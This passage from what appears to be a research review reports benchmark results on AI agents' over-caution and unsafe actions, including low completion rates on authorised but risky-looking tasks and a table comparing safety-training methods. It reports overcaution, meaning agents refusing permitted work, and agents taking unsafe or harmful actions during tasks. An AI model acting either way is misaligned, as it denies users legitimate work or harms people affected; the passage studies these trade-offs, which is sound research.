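Most of these experiments measure over-caution only indirectly, through success on ordinary tasks. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests it more directly with four versions of the same job: one that is plainly harmless, one that is harmless and authorised but looks risky, one that looks routine but requires an unauthorised action, and one that is openly harmful. The tools and steps stay much the same, so a failure on the risky-looking version is less likely to come from lack of skill.

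GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4% on the same two measures. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B was less safe but completed more of the authorised tasks, scoring 66.4% and 90.2%, against 97.4% and 37.1% for the standard version. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's 99.5% on safety and completed 58.7% of the authorised tasks, so high safety doesn't require quite as much caution as GPT-5.5 shows.

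Yang and colleagues state the goal as maximising the success rate on authorised tasks subject to a cap on unsafe actions. They trained a small module that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned so far in the episode, rather than training an agent with a multiplier. Across ten systems, the module raised completion of risky-looking authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and improved safety on routine-looking unauthorised ones by 5.4. Moving along a fixed trade-off would not have improved both scores. A budget can limit the number of unsafe actions, but the agent also needs to notice the fact that makes an action unsafe, such as a missing backup.

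### The methods against agent conditions

The table compares the training methods on the conditions that matter for long-running agents. The figures for the two robot methods are from the arm tests on trained layouts. Their harm rate is the share of episodes that finished the task but touched an obstacle, so their full collision rate is higher. In every row, harm was common enough to appear in ordinary training, unlike most of the serious incidents developers have reported.

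| Method | Budget | Episode length | Harm frequency | Source of the cost signal | Over-caution measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, clinical agent | Zero wrong endings, $100 of tests | Up to 10 turns | 90% of required referrals missed before training | Records checked by physicians | Yes, as needless referrals |
| SafeVLA, robot | Yes | About 295 steps | At least 9% of episodes after training | Hand-written costs | Only through task success |
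| SafeDojo, robot | 0.2 on predicted contact | About 270 steps | At least 11% of episodes after training | Learned contact predictor | Only through task success |
| Fixed weights, search agent | None | Up to 3 searches | 32% of harmful prompts before safety training | AI judge | Partly, through helpfulness and question answering |
| Rubric scores, tool-using agent | None | Up to 4 turns | Average risk score of 53% before training | Programmed checks and an AI judge | Partly, through ordinary tool use |
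| Pairwise judging, tool-using agent | None | Several tool calls | Harm score of 0.06–0.18 on malicious tasks before training | AI judge comparing episodes | Yes, as refusals of benign tasks |
| Safety training, then helpfulness training | None | Up to 8,000 tokens | Common in all 19 open-weight models tested | AI evaluator with a list of risks | Partly, through a helpfulness score |
| Written rules from warnings | No warnings, as a goal only | Short grid and text tasks | Often about once per episode without the rules | Simulator's hidden score | Only through task reward |
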